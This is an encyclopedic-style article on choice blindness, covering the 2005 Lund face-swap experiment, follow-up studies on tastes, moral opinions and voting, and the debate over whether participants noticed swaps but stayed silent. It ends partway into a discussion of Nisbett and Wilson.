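# Choice blindness: people defending choices they never made

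## The 2005 experiment with swapped photographs

Choice blindness is people's failure to report that an option presented as their choice is not the one they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Sverker Sikström of Lund University in Sweden, with Andreas Olsson of New York University, named the effect in a short 2005 paper in *Science*. Researchers have since looked for it in tastes, moral opinions and voting intentions, and still disagree about whether the people who say nothing have failed to notice the switch.

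In each round of the original experiment, a participant sat across a table from an experimenter, who held up two photographs of women's faces, one in each hand. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. When the participant picked it up, the experimenter asked why they had chosen it. In most rounds it was the photograph they had pointed to. In a few, the manipulated trials, it was the other one, and the participant had to explain a choice they had never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that most people in this position raised no objection and gave a reason.

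The swap was a card trick that Peter Rosengren, a Swedish close-up magician, helped to develop, according to Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006). In a manipulated trial, the experimenter held two cards in each hand, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each visible photograph. The visible card had a black back made of the same material as the table cover. The hidden card had a red back, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. When the experimenter laid the pair face down, the hidden card ended up on top. He slid that card over and left the other behind, where its black back blended into the table cover. Because the office was brightly lit, he also covered the leftover card with his sleeve until he could rake it into a compartment at the end of the table. The participant lost sight of the face for about two seconds.

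The procedure builds on change blindness, which Rensink (2008), in *On the Applications of Change Blindness*, defines as an inability to perceive changes that are easy to see once noticed. It happens when something, such as an arm passing in front of the change, masks the sudden visual signal that would normally draw the eye there. Johansson and colleagues added a choice and a request for reasons. The choice should make the change easier to catch, since people are better at spotting changes to things that are central to a scene or that interest them, and a face they have just picked as the prettier of two would seem to qualify. When participants miss the swap anyway, the researchers can study the reasons they give.

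### Design and scoring

The researchers recruited 120 people, some of them students, with an average age of 26, and told them the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. They later excluded two who had seen how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. Each participant judged 15 pairs of grayscale photographs. The swaps always came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, which gave 354 manipulated trials for the remaining 118 people. The experimenter asked participants to explain their choices on these three pairs and, for comparison, on three unswapped pairs. Participants knew from the start that they would be asked for reasons, though not when, so they had some reason to pay attention to why they were choosing.

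Groups differed in how long they had to decide and in how similar the swapped photographs were. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. The swapped pairs were either fairly similar or fairly dissimilar. On a scale from 1 to 10, independent raters gave the similar set an average similarity of 5.7 and the dissimilar set 3.4.

A swap counted as concurrently detected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it at the time, whether by saying that the faces had changed or by indicating that something had gone wrong with the choice. The researchers assessed retrospective detection in an interview afterwards. The experimenter first asked participants what they thought of the experiment and whether they had found anything odd about it, then asked about anything strange in the pictures. People who still voiced no suspicion heard a description of a hypothetical experiment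 with swapped faces. Finally, the experimenter explained what had happened and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes went through the photographs they had supposedly chosen and picked out the ones they thought were swaps. A correct pick counted as a retrospective detection. If someone picked the right photograph along with some wrong ones, the researchers classed it as a "possible" retrospective detection and still included it in the total.

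This way of counting detections is generous. Johansson and colleagues note that they would have recorded only one retrospective detection if they had ended the interview after asking whether participants had noticed anything odd. Participants reported nearly all the others under more pointed questioning. The experimenter asked the last question after revealing the trick, when a participant might claim to have been suspicious partly to save face.

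By contrast, the concurrent measure is strict because it relies on people volunteering that something is wrong. The authors acknowledge that requiring participants to answer "is this the face you chose?" after every trial would probably have turned up more detections. They left the question out because they wanted to imitate an everyday situation in which nobody has a reason to be on guard. They had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them. The detection rates therefore measure what unsuspecting people report, which may be much less than they are able to see.

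### How many swaps people caught

Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Even in the most favourable condition, with dissimilar faces and unlimited time, they caught no more than 27% at the time. Having five seconds instead of two made no significant difference, though people who set their own pace caught more.

How similar the two faces looked made no difference either, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect is robust. That seems a bit strong. The average similarity ratings of the two sets of pairs differed by only 2.3 points on a ten-point scale, and individual ratings within each set varied by about as much, so a wider gap might have made a difference.

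Even with the detections that emerged in the interviews, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, or about 92. Roughly half of these detections were retrospective.

Both percentages are shares of trials, and *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) repeats this for the 26%. Later papers sometimes turn them into shares of people. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that only 13% of the participants detected the change. With three swaps per person, the 46 concurrent detections could have come from as few as 16 people or as many as 46, or 14% to 39% of the sample. By the same arithmetic, the 26% of trials could correspond to anywhere from 26% to 78% of participants. It is therefore quite possible that, by the most generous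 count of detections, a majority of participants caught at least one swap.

The researchers think that even 26% is inflated. Someone who catches one swap becomes suspicious and starts checking, so their later trials no longer show what an unsuspecting person would report. The researchers therefore also calculated the overall rate without the trials that followed each participant's first detection, and it fell significantly. This correction is reasonable, but the fall does not by itself prove that suspicion spreads from one trial to the next, because the correction also gives less weight to observant people. Suppose half of the participants caught all three swaps and the other half caught none. The pooled detection rate would be 50% before the correction and 25% after it, even though nobody's behaviour changed.

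Before the card experiment, the team tried the idea on a computer. Participants saw two abstract patterns for a second and a half, then moved the cursor to the one they preferred, crossing a small coloured square on the way. As they crossed it, the whole screen flashed the same colour for a twentieth of a second, which hid the patterns changing places. The twenty participants detected 19% of the swaps, counting both kinds of detection.

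A version with women's faces had five swaps in 30 rounds, and 22 people caught 32% of the swaps, or 20% after the correction. Thirteen of the 22 people (59%) caught at least one. In a version with men's faces, 18 people caught 37% of the swaps, or 29% after the correction. Eye tracking in this version confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, so simply failing to look doesn't explain the missed swaps.

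The screen versions also remove the conjuror, which makes it somewhat less awkward for participants to say they were tricked. Johansson, Hall and Sikström later published work with patterns and women's faces in *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (2008). Participants in that work also took a surprise memory test, and they often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

### The reasons people gave

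In 2006, Johansson and colleagues explained why they had expected the reasons people gave after a swap to sound different. A person describing a face they had turned down should show less feeling, give less detail because they had prepared no reasons for choosing it, and sound less certain. Independent raters who did not know which answers followed a swap scored the transcripts for these three qualities on five-point scales and found no differences. The answers also did not differ in length (an average of 38 characters after a swap and 33 otherwise), in the amount of laughter, or in how often people could give no reason at all.

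Boredom may explain this, if participants said as little as possible in every round. The authors doubt it, since the average scores for emotion, detail and certainty all fell between 3.1 and 3.5, around the middle of the scale. Still, answers of about 35 characters, or a handful of words, leave little room for a difference to show.

One difference was that, after a swap, people more often questioned their own motives while answering. The difference was statistically clear, but such questioning appeared in only 5% of the answers about swapped faces.

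Johansson and colleagues suggest a radical interpretation of these results. If people's reasons for choices they never made look just like their ordinary reasons, they may be inventing the ordinary ones too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had raised this suspicion about self-reports in 1977. Similar averages cannot establish that people invent their ordinary reasons. The researchers had to compare the content of each answer with the two photographs to find out what it was about.

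Some answers fit only the swapped face. Scientific American quotes a man who said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so earrings cannot have been his reason. Giving such false reasons without any intent to deceive is called confabulation. Other answers fit only the original face. In the 2005 paper's example, a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman says "I chose her because she smiled". The woman in the original photograph was smiling, so something of the original choice survived in the explanation.

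Only these two kinds of answer show which face the speaker was describing, because each names a feature that only one of the faces has. "She has a nice face" could be a fresh invention about the photograph in hand, or a reason left over from the original choice that fits both women. The researchers counted an answer as belonging to one face only when all three raters agreed. They arranged the rest along a rough scale, with "I simply love this girl" nearer the confabulated end and "I don't know" nearer the truthful one, but they ordered the middle by their own sense of what was likely.

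In ordinary trials, participants hold the photograph they chose, so an invented reason would fit it as well as a remembered one, and researchers cannot tell the two apart. The swaps show that healthy people sometimes confabulate about a choice they made seconds earlier. The method cannot directly measure how often they do so when nobody has tampered with the choice.

### What participants believed, and what the authors left open

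In the interview, the experimenter asked participants who had not voiced any suspicion whether they would notice if the faces were swapped in a hypothetical experiment. Of the participants who had caught nothing, 84% believed they would. In the computer versions, the figure was about 87%. The authors call this overconfidence "choice blindness blindness", and they report that many participants reacted with surprise, and sometimes disbelief, when they learned the truth.

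Johansson also takes this as evidence that the participants who said nothing had not noticed the swap. If they had noticed, they must have kept quiet, claimed that they would notice such a swap, and then faked their astonishment. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils during swaps and argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many do notice but keep quiet.

Johansson and colleagues said their experiment warranted no conclusions about the mechanism, but they considered the usual explanations of change blindness. Perhaps participants never took in the faces properly, or forgot their choice during the two seconds when the card was out of sight. The new photograph may have overwritten the memory of the old one. Or participants may have retained both faces but never compared them, or stored them in a form they could not consciously access. Johansson and colleagues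 thought all of these explanations were viable but hard to reconcile with common theories of decision-making, because someone who chooses between two faces on their looks, with as much time as they want, should have taken in what the faces look like and should remember which one they wanted. They thought it was too early to say whether choice blindness and change blindness share a cause. The experiment recorded only what people said and did, so it could not distinguish a participant who forgot the first face from one who remembered it but never compared it with the second.

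## Tastes, moral opinions and politics: how often swaps are caught

The effect has also been found by researchers outside the Lund group, without the card trick. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer version of the face task run in Singapore. The 32 participants each saw twenty pairs of faces, with five swaps, and typed reasons for their choices. Participants caught 16.9% of the swaps as they happened, close to the 13% in the 2005 study. Twelve people caught at least one. Another twelve mentioned a swap only when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems, so on this looser count three quarters of the participants had noticed something.

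Still, few people have settled views about a stranger's face. Other experiments used subjects on which people should have firmer views, such as their taste in food, their moral opinions and their choice of government.

### Tastes and other everyday choices

For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund. Posing as consultants checking the quality of the shop's products, they asked 180 customers which of two jams tasted better and which of two teas smelled better. They made one swap per customer, with either the jams or the teas.

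Each jar was two small containers glued together at the base, with a lid at both ends and a paper wrapper over the join. One end held the first jam and the other the second. The customer tasted from the top of one jar, and while one experimenter asked for a rating, the other screwed the lid back on and put the jar down the other way up. The experimenters did the same with the second jar. When the customer named a favourite and took another spoonful from that jar, they got the jam they had just turned down.

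Customers objected on the spot to about 14% of the swaps and claimed afterwards to have noticed another 6% or 7%. In a further 12% or so, they remarked that the second sample was stronger, sweeter or otherwise different, without concluding that it was the wrong one. Hall and colleagues count all three groups as detections, which gives 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea. Without the third group, the rate is about 21%. Even with all three counted, customers caught fewer than half of the swaps between the most different pairs (cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, mango and aniseed tea). Customers rated the samples as easy to tell apart, averaging 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea on a ten-point scale, but the experiment included no blind test of whether they could.

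Half of the customers knew they would take home a jar or packet of whatever they chose. The researchers expected this to make people more attentive. It made no difference for jam, and with tea, customers expecting a gift caught fewer of the swaps (19.6%) than the others did (46.3%). The researchers suggest that the gift made people less willing to complain, or that people without a gift claimed to have noticed swaps they had missed. They favour the second explanation, but the first seems at least as plausible, since it is awkward to correct someone who is about to give you a present, though neither explains why the gift made no difference for jam.

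In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) tested choices about hypothetical pensions, which should matter more to people than choices about jam. They analysed the choices of 98 people in Ireland who built portfolios of three to six funds from realistic brochures. The experimenters then replaced one fund before showing the portfolio on a screen. Participants caught between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. The result is a range because the session ended at the first detection. The higher figure assumes that people who caught an early swap between similar funds would also have caught the later one between dissimilar funds.

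Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, tested whether people catch more swaps when a choice matters to them personally. They asked 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between classroom chairs, among other things, and told some of them that the headmaster would use their answers to refurnish the school. These pupils caught 11.1% of the swaps at the time, against 9.5% for pupils who heard nothing about their own school. Children aged 7 to 10 caught about half of the swaps between plastic toys. At the end, each child's present was the eraser they had not chosen, and again only about half objected. The two age groups may have differed because of the procedure, since the adolescents had to write a comment on a sheet of paper, whereas the children faced an experimenter who might have made a mistake.

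### Moral statements that reverse themselves

Moral opinions are a harder test, because people are supposed to have reasons for them already. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page survey on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles and the rest rated concrete issues then in the Swedish news, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

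Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered the same statements in reversed form. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of stronger glue there pulled the slip off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were next to the reversed statements.

One of the statements was that the government should be forbidden from large-scale surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Suppose someone who strongly opposes surveillance marks 9. After the slip comes off, the statement reads that such surveillance should be permitted, but the 9 remains. The participant reads it aloud, the experimenter sums up ("so you do agree that...") and the two discuss why. Each participant discussed three statements, two of them reversed. The researchers left out ratings of 5 because a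 neutral answer stays neutral when the statement is reversed.

Participants spontaneously caught 33.8% of the reversed statements of principle and 48.6% of the reversed statements about current issues. Including reversals they claimed afterwards to have noticed raises the rates to 44.4% and 50.0%. (The paper's pooled totals do not add up.) These rates are higher than for faces or jam, perhaps because people taking a survey can easily blame a mismatch on their own mistake. Nearly everyone who objected assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

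Even so, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. The undetected reversals moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these were not statements they felt lukewarm about. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged from transcripts which side people had argued for. Counting only unanimous judgements, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

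People in the pension experiment did this much less. McLaughlin and Somerville had raters sort 115 explanations that followed unnoticed swaps. Of these explanations, 62% described the fund the person had originally picked, and only 20% contained details that contradicted the original choice. So people can miss a swap without adopting the new position, though a survey participant who has just read the reversed statement aloud has little chance to do so.

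### Political views before an election

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick on the streets in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While participants rated twelve policies on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of the 113 people in the manipulated group. They each discussed about four of the altered answers, and corrected 22% of those they discussed.

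The same group of researchers tried a gentler change in the United States in 2016. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits by marking a line between their pictures. The experimenter then moved the most one-sided marks towards the middle. One man had put "experienced" 94% of the way to Clinton, got it back at 59%, and explained that both were experienced in their field. The 69 people in this group corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed. This rate is among the lowest in these experiments, but the change was also among the mildest. People have less to object to when a strong preference has become a slight one than when their answer now supports the other side.

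An online version moved five of each participant's answers towards neutral, and the 405 participants corrected 41% of the changes. Clinton and Trump supporters did equally well. Strandberg and colleagues think the difference between 12% on paper and 41% online may depend on what people find plausible. People don't expect a paper form to change, so a participant who sees an unexpected mark infers that it must be their own opinion, but websites often lose or garble data. The researchers also mention that online participants did not have to defend the altered answers aloud, that the election was closer, and that the instructions asked them to look over their answers in case question order had affected them. The instructions alone may well explain the difference, because they told participants to check their answers.

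Results from Argentina also count somewhat against the idea that people simply trust paper more. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish survey before the 2015 presidential run-off, testing 56 people face to face in Buenos Aires and about 2,500 online. Participants caught 40% of the altered answers they discussed in person and 45% online, a small difference.

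The rates so far are as follows.

| Material and study | People given swaps | What counted as catching a swap | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Taya and colleagues | 32 | Comment at the time | 16.9% |
| Jam and tea, Hall and colleagues | 180 | Comment at the time, later claim, or remark that the sample seemed different | 33.3% (jam), 32.2% (tea) |
| Pension funds, McLaughlin and Somerville | 98 | Comment at the time or later claim | 28.5–37.2% |
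| Classroom chairs, Sauerland and colleagues | 87 | Written comment at the time | About 10% |
| Toys, Sauerland and colleagues | 117 | Telling the experimenter at the time | 51–57% |
| Moral principles, Hall and colleagues | 81 | Correction at the time | 33.8% |
| Moral issues, Hall and colleagues | 79 | Correction at the time | 48.6% |
| Swedish policies, Hall and colleagues | 113 | Correction during discussion | 22% |
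| US candidates on paper, Strandberg and colleagues | 69 | Correction during discussion | 12% |
| US candidates online, Strandberg and colleagues | 405 | Editing an answer when asked to check it | 41% |
| Argentine policies in person, Rieznik and colleagues | 56 | Objection during discussion | 40% |
| Argentine policies online, Rieznik and colleagues | About 2,500 | Wanting to change an answer when asked | 45% |

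These figures come from different measures, so they can't be ranked. The jam rate would be 14% under Taya and colleagues' counting method. For the two online rates, the researchers invited participants to change their answers, which some people do for reasons other than noticing a swap. In Argentina, participants also wanted to change about 7% of the answers that hadn't been altered.

### What makes people more likely to catch a swap

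A strong opinion on the particular item is the best-supported factor in whether people catch a swap. In the moral survey, participants were more likely to catch a reversal the further their rating was from neutral. In the face-to-face Argentine study, detection rose from about 14% for the weakest opinions to 40% for the strongest. But stronger opinions were also moved further, so people may have been noticing the size of the change. Reversing a 9 on the moral scale shifts it by eight points, while reversing a 6 shifts it by two. The online Argentine survey has the same problem because it moved every altered answer to just past the midpoint. In the Swedish election study, the size of the change made no difference to whether people corrected it. This is some evidence that the opinion matters and not just the distance, although the experimenters chose the distances by eye to make the changes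 look believable.

In the moral survey, participants missed 31.4% of reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Rieznik and colleagues therefore overstate things when they conclude that it is almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement.

People who said they had strong moral opinions in general caught no more reversals than others, and neither did Swedes who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views. The one exception was that politically active participants caught more reversals on current moral issues than on abstract principles.

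The evidence linking confidence to detection is weaker than it looks. In the online Argentine survey, people caught about 85% of the swaps when they had low confidence in the answer and about 5% when they had high confidence. But the researchers asked about confidence after the swap, so low confidence may just mean that the person had noticed something wrong. Even people who let both swaps pass tended to be less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, though customers at the jam stand showed no such drop. Taya and colleagues asked about certainty before the swap, which is the better order. Certainty predicted detection, but only among people who had already caught one swap, and that result is based on just 30 trials.

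People caught more swaps when the options were less alike for jam and tea, but not for the classroom chairs or the faces in the 2005 study. Similarity also seemed to matter for pension funds, where participants caught 24.5% of swaps between similar funds and at least 33.8% between dissimilar ones. However, the dissimilar swap always came later, when participants had had more practice.

McLaughlin and Somerville found mixed results for familiarity with finance. Participants were eight percentage points more likely to catch a swap for each extra question they got right on a short test of financial knowledge, but 25 points less likely if they already had a pension. The authors guess that people with pensions were less interested. The chance of catching a swap was also four points higher for each extra minute participants spent on a portfolio, and six points lower for each extra fund in it.

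People who catch one swap are more likely to catch others. In the Singapore study, the number of swaps a person had already caught was the strongest predictor of whether they would catch the next one. As in the 2005 study, catching a swap may make people suspicious, or some people may just be more observant than others. If suspicion is the reason, it often doesn't last, since seven of the twelve people who caught a swap missed a later one.

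### Effects on later preferences and votes

If someone accepts a swap and argues for it, they might come to prefer what they were given. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013) by having 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice, with swaps only in the first round. People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time after an ordinary trial, but 56.6% of the time after a swap. After an unnoticed swap the figure was 43.8%, so people picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not. They also rated the rejected faces as more attractive at the end of the session.

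Taya and colleagues point out a flaw in having participants rate both faces right after each explanation, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. That order could have raised its rating, and people may then have stayed consistent with it. In the Singapore experiment, participants therefore rated all the faces one by one, in random order, after making all their choices. The effect was still there about six minutes after the choice, but it was smaller. After a swap, people on average still preferred their original choice by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.91 when they had explained an unswapped choice.

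About 16 days later, 25 of the participants rated the faces again. The gaps were now 0.55 and 0.58, so the effect of the swap had disappeared. A slight lasting effect could go undetected in a sample this small, but these ratings show no sign of one.

A lasting effect would matter most for votes, and the Swedish and Argentine results on this conflict. In Sweden, the experimenters added up each participant's altered answers to show which coalition they favoured. For 92% of the manipulated group, the total contradicted their original position, and all of these people accepted it as their own. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line at the start and again after seeing their score. In the manipulated group, the mark moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side that the false score favoured, compared with 1.7 millimetres in the control group.

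Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the manipulated group were open to changing sides, while polls put undecided voters at about 10%. Only 10% of the group switched from one coalition to the other. Another 19% went from a definite preference to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to a definite preference. The remaining 12% were undecided both before and after, so the swap had no visible effect on them. (The parts sum to 47% because of rounding.) About 18% of the group were therefore undecided before the swap, which explains part of the gap between the 48% and the polls.

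In Buenos Aires, none of the 56 participants who had named a candidate changed their minds after seeing a false score. At the Swedish rate, five or six of them would have switched, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Online, 5% of the manipulated group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, not a significant difference. The online version was a weaker test because it only told people that an algorithm had placed them closer to the other candidate, without adding up the altered answers in front of them.

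Several differences between the countries could explain the conflicting results. The Swedish statements came from the coalitions' own platforms, so a score based on them was relevant to which coalition to vote for. The Argentine researchers had no detailed platforms, so they used statements for or against the outgoing president. Some participants there said the questions had missed what they cared about. Others said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party. Many of the Swedes who did not shift gave a similar reason, citing their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

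The American results fit the idea that people can accept a false account of their particular opinions without changing their overall verdict. In the paper version, 94% of the manipulated group accepted and gave reasons for a summary of their answers, which now labelled nearly all of them "open-minded". Yet in a preregistered comparison, they rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as the control group did.

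Opinions on particular issues may shift for longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who accepted altered answers about political issues shifted their attitudes toward those answers, and that the change was still present a week later. This is compatible with the fading in Singapore, since the delay was shorter and the material was different. Someone who has argued for a policy may remember the arguments, whereas there is much less to remember about why one face looked nicer than another.

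## Did they fail to notice, and where do the reasons come from?

Between pointing to one face and explaining a preference for the other, a participant goes through several steps:

1. They take in the options and which one they picked.
2. They remember this until the result appears.
3. They compare the result with what they remember.
4. If the two don't match, they decide whether to say so.
5. They come up with reasons.

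People fail to notice the swap only if they fail at one of the first three steps. Someone who gets through all three but doesn't mention the swap at the time shows covert detection. Where the reasons come from is a separate question, because someone who noticed can play along and invent reasons, while someone who didn't may still give the reasons they really had. In the pension experiment, most explanations after a missed swap described the fund the person had originally picked.

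### Forgetting the choice

People probably do take in the options. Eye tracking in one of the early Lund experiments confirmed that participants looked at the pictures, and people with unlimited time still missed most swaps. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation, and Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested it directly in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

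The 88 participants, mostly psychology students, rated how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked on a ten-point scale. After a two-second gap, they saw the faces again with their ratings and typed reasons for ten of the ratings. The computer had changed three of those ten by three points each. Participants caught 40.5% of these changes. Later the experimenters told them that some ratings were false, without saying which, and asked them to recall the originals.

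If people miss a change because they have forgotten their answer, they should also be worse at recalling that answer. Participants recalled their original rating exactly for 42.7% of the changes they had missed and 52.3% of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the false rating as their own in under 3% of cases.

With only 264 altered ratings, the experiment could have missed a real difference of five or ten points. Participants may also have judged the faces again instead of remembering their first ratings, in which case the matching answers only show that their taste hadn't changed. But if the false ratings had replaced the real ones in memory, far more people should have repeated the false ones.

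In the Lund group's 2008 surprise memory test, people often remembered the swapped picture as their choice. Sagana and colleagues got a different result, probably because they told people about the alterations first. Someone who knows that the rating on the screen may be false has a reason to try to remember their own, whereas someone who doesn't will probably go by what they last saw. So the original answer often seems to survive in memory, and people either don't check what they are shown against it or do check and don't mention what they find. The recall results fit both possibilities.

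### Noticing and keeping quiet

In a 2006 commentary on Johansson and colleagues' work, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that participants might suspect a mismatch but be unwilling to admit it to the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to test this.

In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which of each pair had the higher rating in a photography contest. In eight rounds, the computer then showed them the other photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the experimenters revealed the trick and gave participants a sheet of all the pairs, on which they marked the ones they thought had been swapped.

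Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps during the experiment. Afterwards, they picked out 83.3% (115 of 138) of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly marked only 3.3% of the other pairs. Ten people had reported none during the experiment, but they later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else.

Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who reported some swaps but not others mostly said they had suspected a wrong key press or a computer error. One participant reacted to an early swap with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew it wasn't their choice, so this isn't confabulation in the usual sense. But it would read much the same in a transcript, which is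 a problem for any study that uses transcripts alone to identify confabulation.

The second experiment used black-and-white photos of women's faces, as in the original studies, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants reported 59.8% of the swaps at the time, but later picked out only 29.4% of the swaps they hadn't reported (20 of 68), against a false-positive rate of 8.7%. However, they also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported, so the memory test must also have missed many swaps they had noticed but not reported.

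A rough correction assumes that people who noticed a swap but didn't report it were as likely to pick it out later as people who reported one (52.7%), and that people who missed it picked it out only at the false-positive rate (8.7%). On those assumptions, people had noticed (29.4 − 8.7) / (52.7 − 8.7), or about 47%, of the unreported swaps. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives about 96%.

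Both estimates may be too high, because people can pass this memory test without having noticed anything. Someone who now knows about the trick may look at a pair, remember explaining the picture on the left, realise that they much prefer the one on the right, and mark it as a swap. The low false-positive rate doesn't rule this out, since the same reasoning would correctly lead them to leave ordinary rounds unmarked. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have influenced the answers.

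Participants' statements before the reveal are therefore stronger evidence. When the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment and 11 of the 20 in the second mentioned the changed selections. Only some of these people had already reported swaps during the experiment.

### Does this apply to the card trick?

Participants in the 2005 experiment caught no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting the detections that came out in the interviews, whereas Grassi and colleagues' participants reported or later picked out 92% with the colour photographs and 72% with the faces. If people in 2005 had noticed most of the swaps they let pass, it is strange that they left about three quarters of all the swaps unreported even after the experimenters had asked directly. The difference may be partly due to the number of swaps, since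 eight wrong pictures are harder to dismiss as one's own mistakes than three. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people became more likely to speak up as the swaps went on, and only 10 of the 41 people in the first experiment reported the first swap.

The Lund researchers also point out that their participants were surprised at the debriefing and believed they would have noticed a swap. In his thesis, Johansson counts about 790 undetected swaps among some 470 people and thinks it unlikely that he and his colleagues misclassified all of them. That's true, but if half of the people who said nothing had noticed, the published rates would greatly exaggerate how often people fail to notice.

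Grassi and colleagues say their results may not fully apply to card tricks. A computer can plausibly show the wrong picture, but a photograph can't plausibly change as it slides across a table, so someone who feels they are holding the wrong face may conclude that they have misremembered. They have noticed a mismatch and explained it away, so they aren't hiding anything when they later act surprised. Still, the researchers see no reason why covert detection should happen only on computers, and a participant facing a live experimenter may be even more reluctant to complain.

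Participants who don't report a switch may have missed it, or may have noticed and stayed silent out of politeness. In a doctoral thesis at Lund, Vogel told participants to look for false feedback, and they still failed to detect some of it. Politeness can't explain those misses. People who aren't warned presumably miss at least as much, so some of the blindness is probably real.

### Pupils and brain activity

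Grassi and colleagues measured pupil size to look for evidence of noticing that didn't depend on what people said. In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than in ordinary rounds, including when the participant did not report the swap.

Pärnamets and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, had already found something similar in 2023, although their participants' pupils widened more for reported swaps than for unreported ones. They interpreted the widening after unreported swaps as mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues object that the earlier study had no memory test, so its unreported swaps were probably a mix of swaps people missed and swaps they let pass. They add that participants took longer to respond when they accepted a swap than in ordinary rounds, which may also point to some awareness.

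Their own face experiment doesn't settle the matter. Pupils widened about as much for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later as for those they reported. Participants may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, as they forgot many of the swaps they had reported. But pupils may also respond to mismatches that never reach awareness, which would produce the same result. The colour photographs would have been a better test because people remembered them well, but only 16 such swaps had usable pupil recordings.

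Grassi and colleagues cite a 2024 brain-imaging study by Vogel and colleagues in which swaps increased activity in regions involved in error monitoring and surprise. Both kinds of measurement suggest that the brain often registers the mismatch, so the comparison in step 3 takes place in some form. Neither can show whether the person was aware of the mismatch.

### Indifference and changes of mind

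Some people may notice a swap and not care. One participant in the photograph experiment said "It was a 50:50 decision" and later correctly marked that pair as swapped. In both experiments, people were more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in their choice, but confidence had little or no effect on whether they identified the swap afterwards. Grassi and colleagues conclude that unsure participants also noticed the swaps but were more willing to let them go unmentioned. The photograph task may have encouraged this, since participants were guessing other people's ratings and had no preference of their own to defend.

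Others may have changed their minds, perhaps without realising it. Seeing the rejected picture again, on its own, gives people a chance to find something they like about it. Their reasons would then be honest reasons for what they prefer now, and wrong only as an account of the earlier choice. This would help explain why people who miss a swap often choose the face they first rejected when they see the pair again.

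Sagana and colleagues' results count somewhat against a lasting change of mind. Their participants hardly ever gave the false rating, whether they were recalling their original ratings or judging the faces afresh. But they had just heard that some of the ratings were false, and may have corrected for that.

### Are ordinary reasons made up too?

The suspicion that people invent their reasons is much older than choice blindness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who explain a choice may be looking for a plausible cause, based on general ideas about what makes people like things, rather than remembering how they chose. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the general idea happens to be correct. For example, someone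 who blames a bad night's sleep on coffee may well be right, but they know this from the common knowledge that coffee keeps people awake, not from observing the caffeine's effect.

Their best-known evidence is a study in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked directly.

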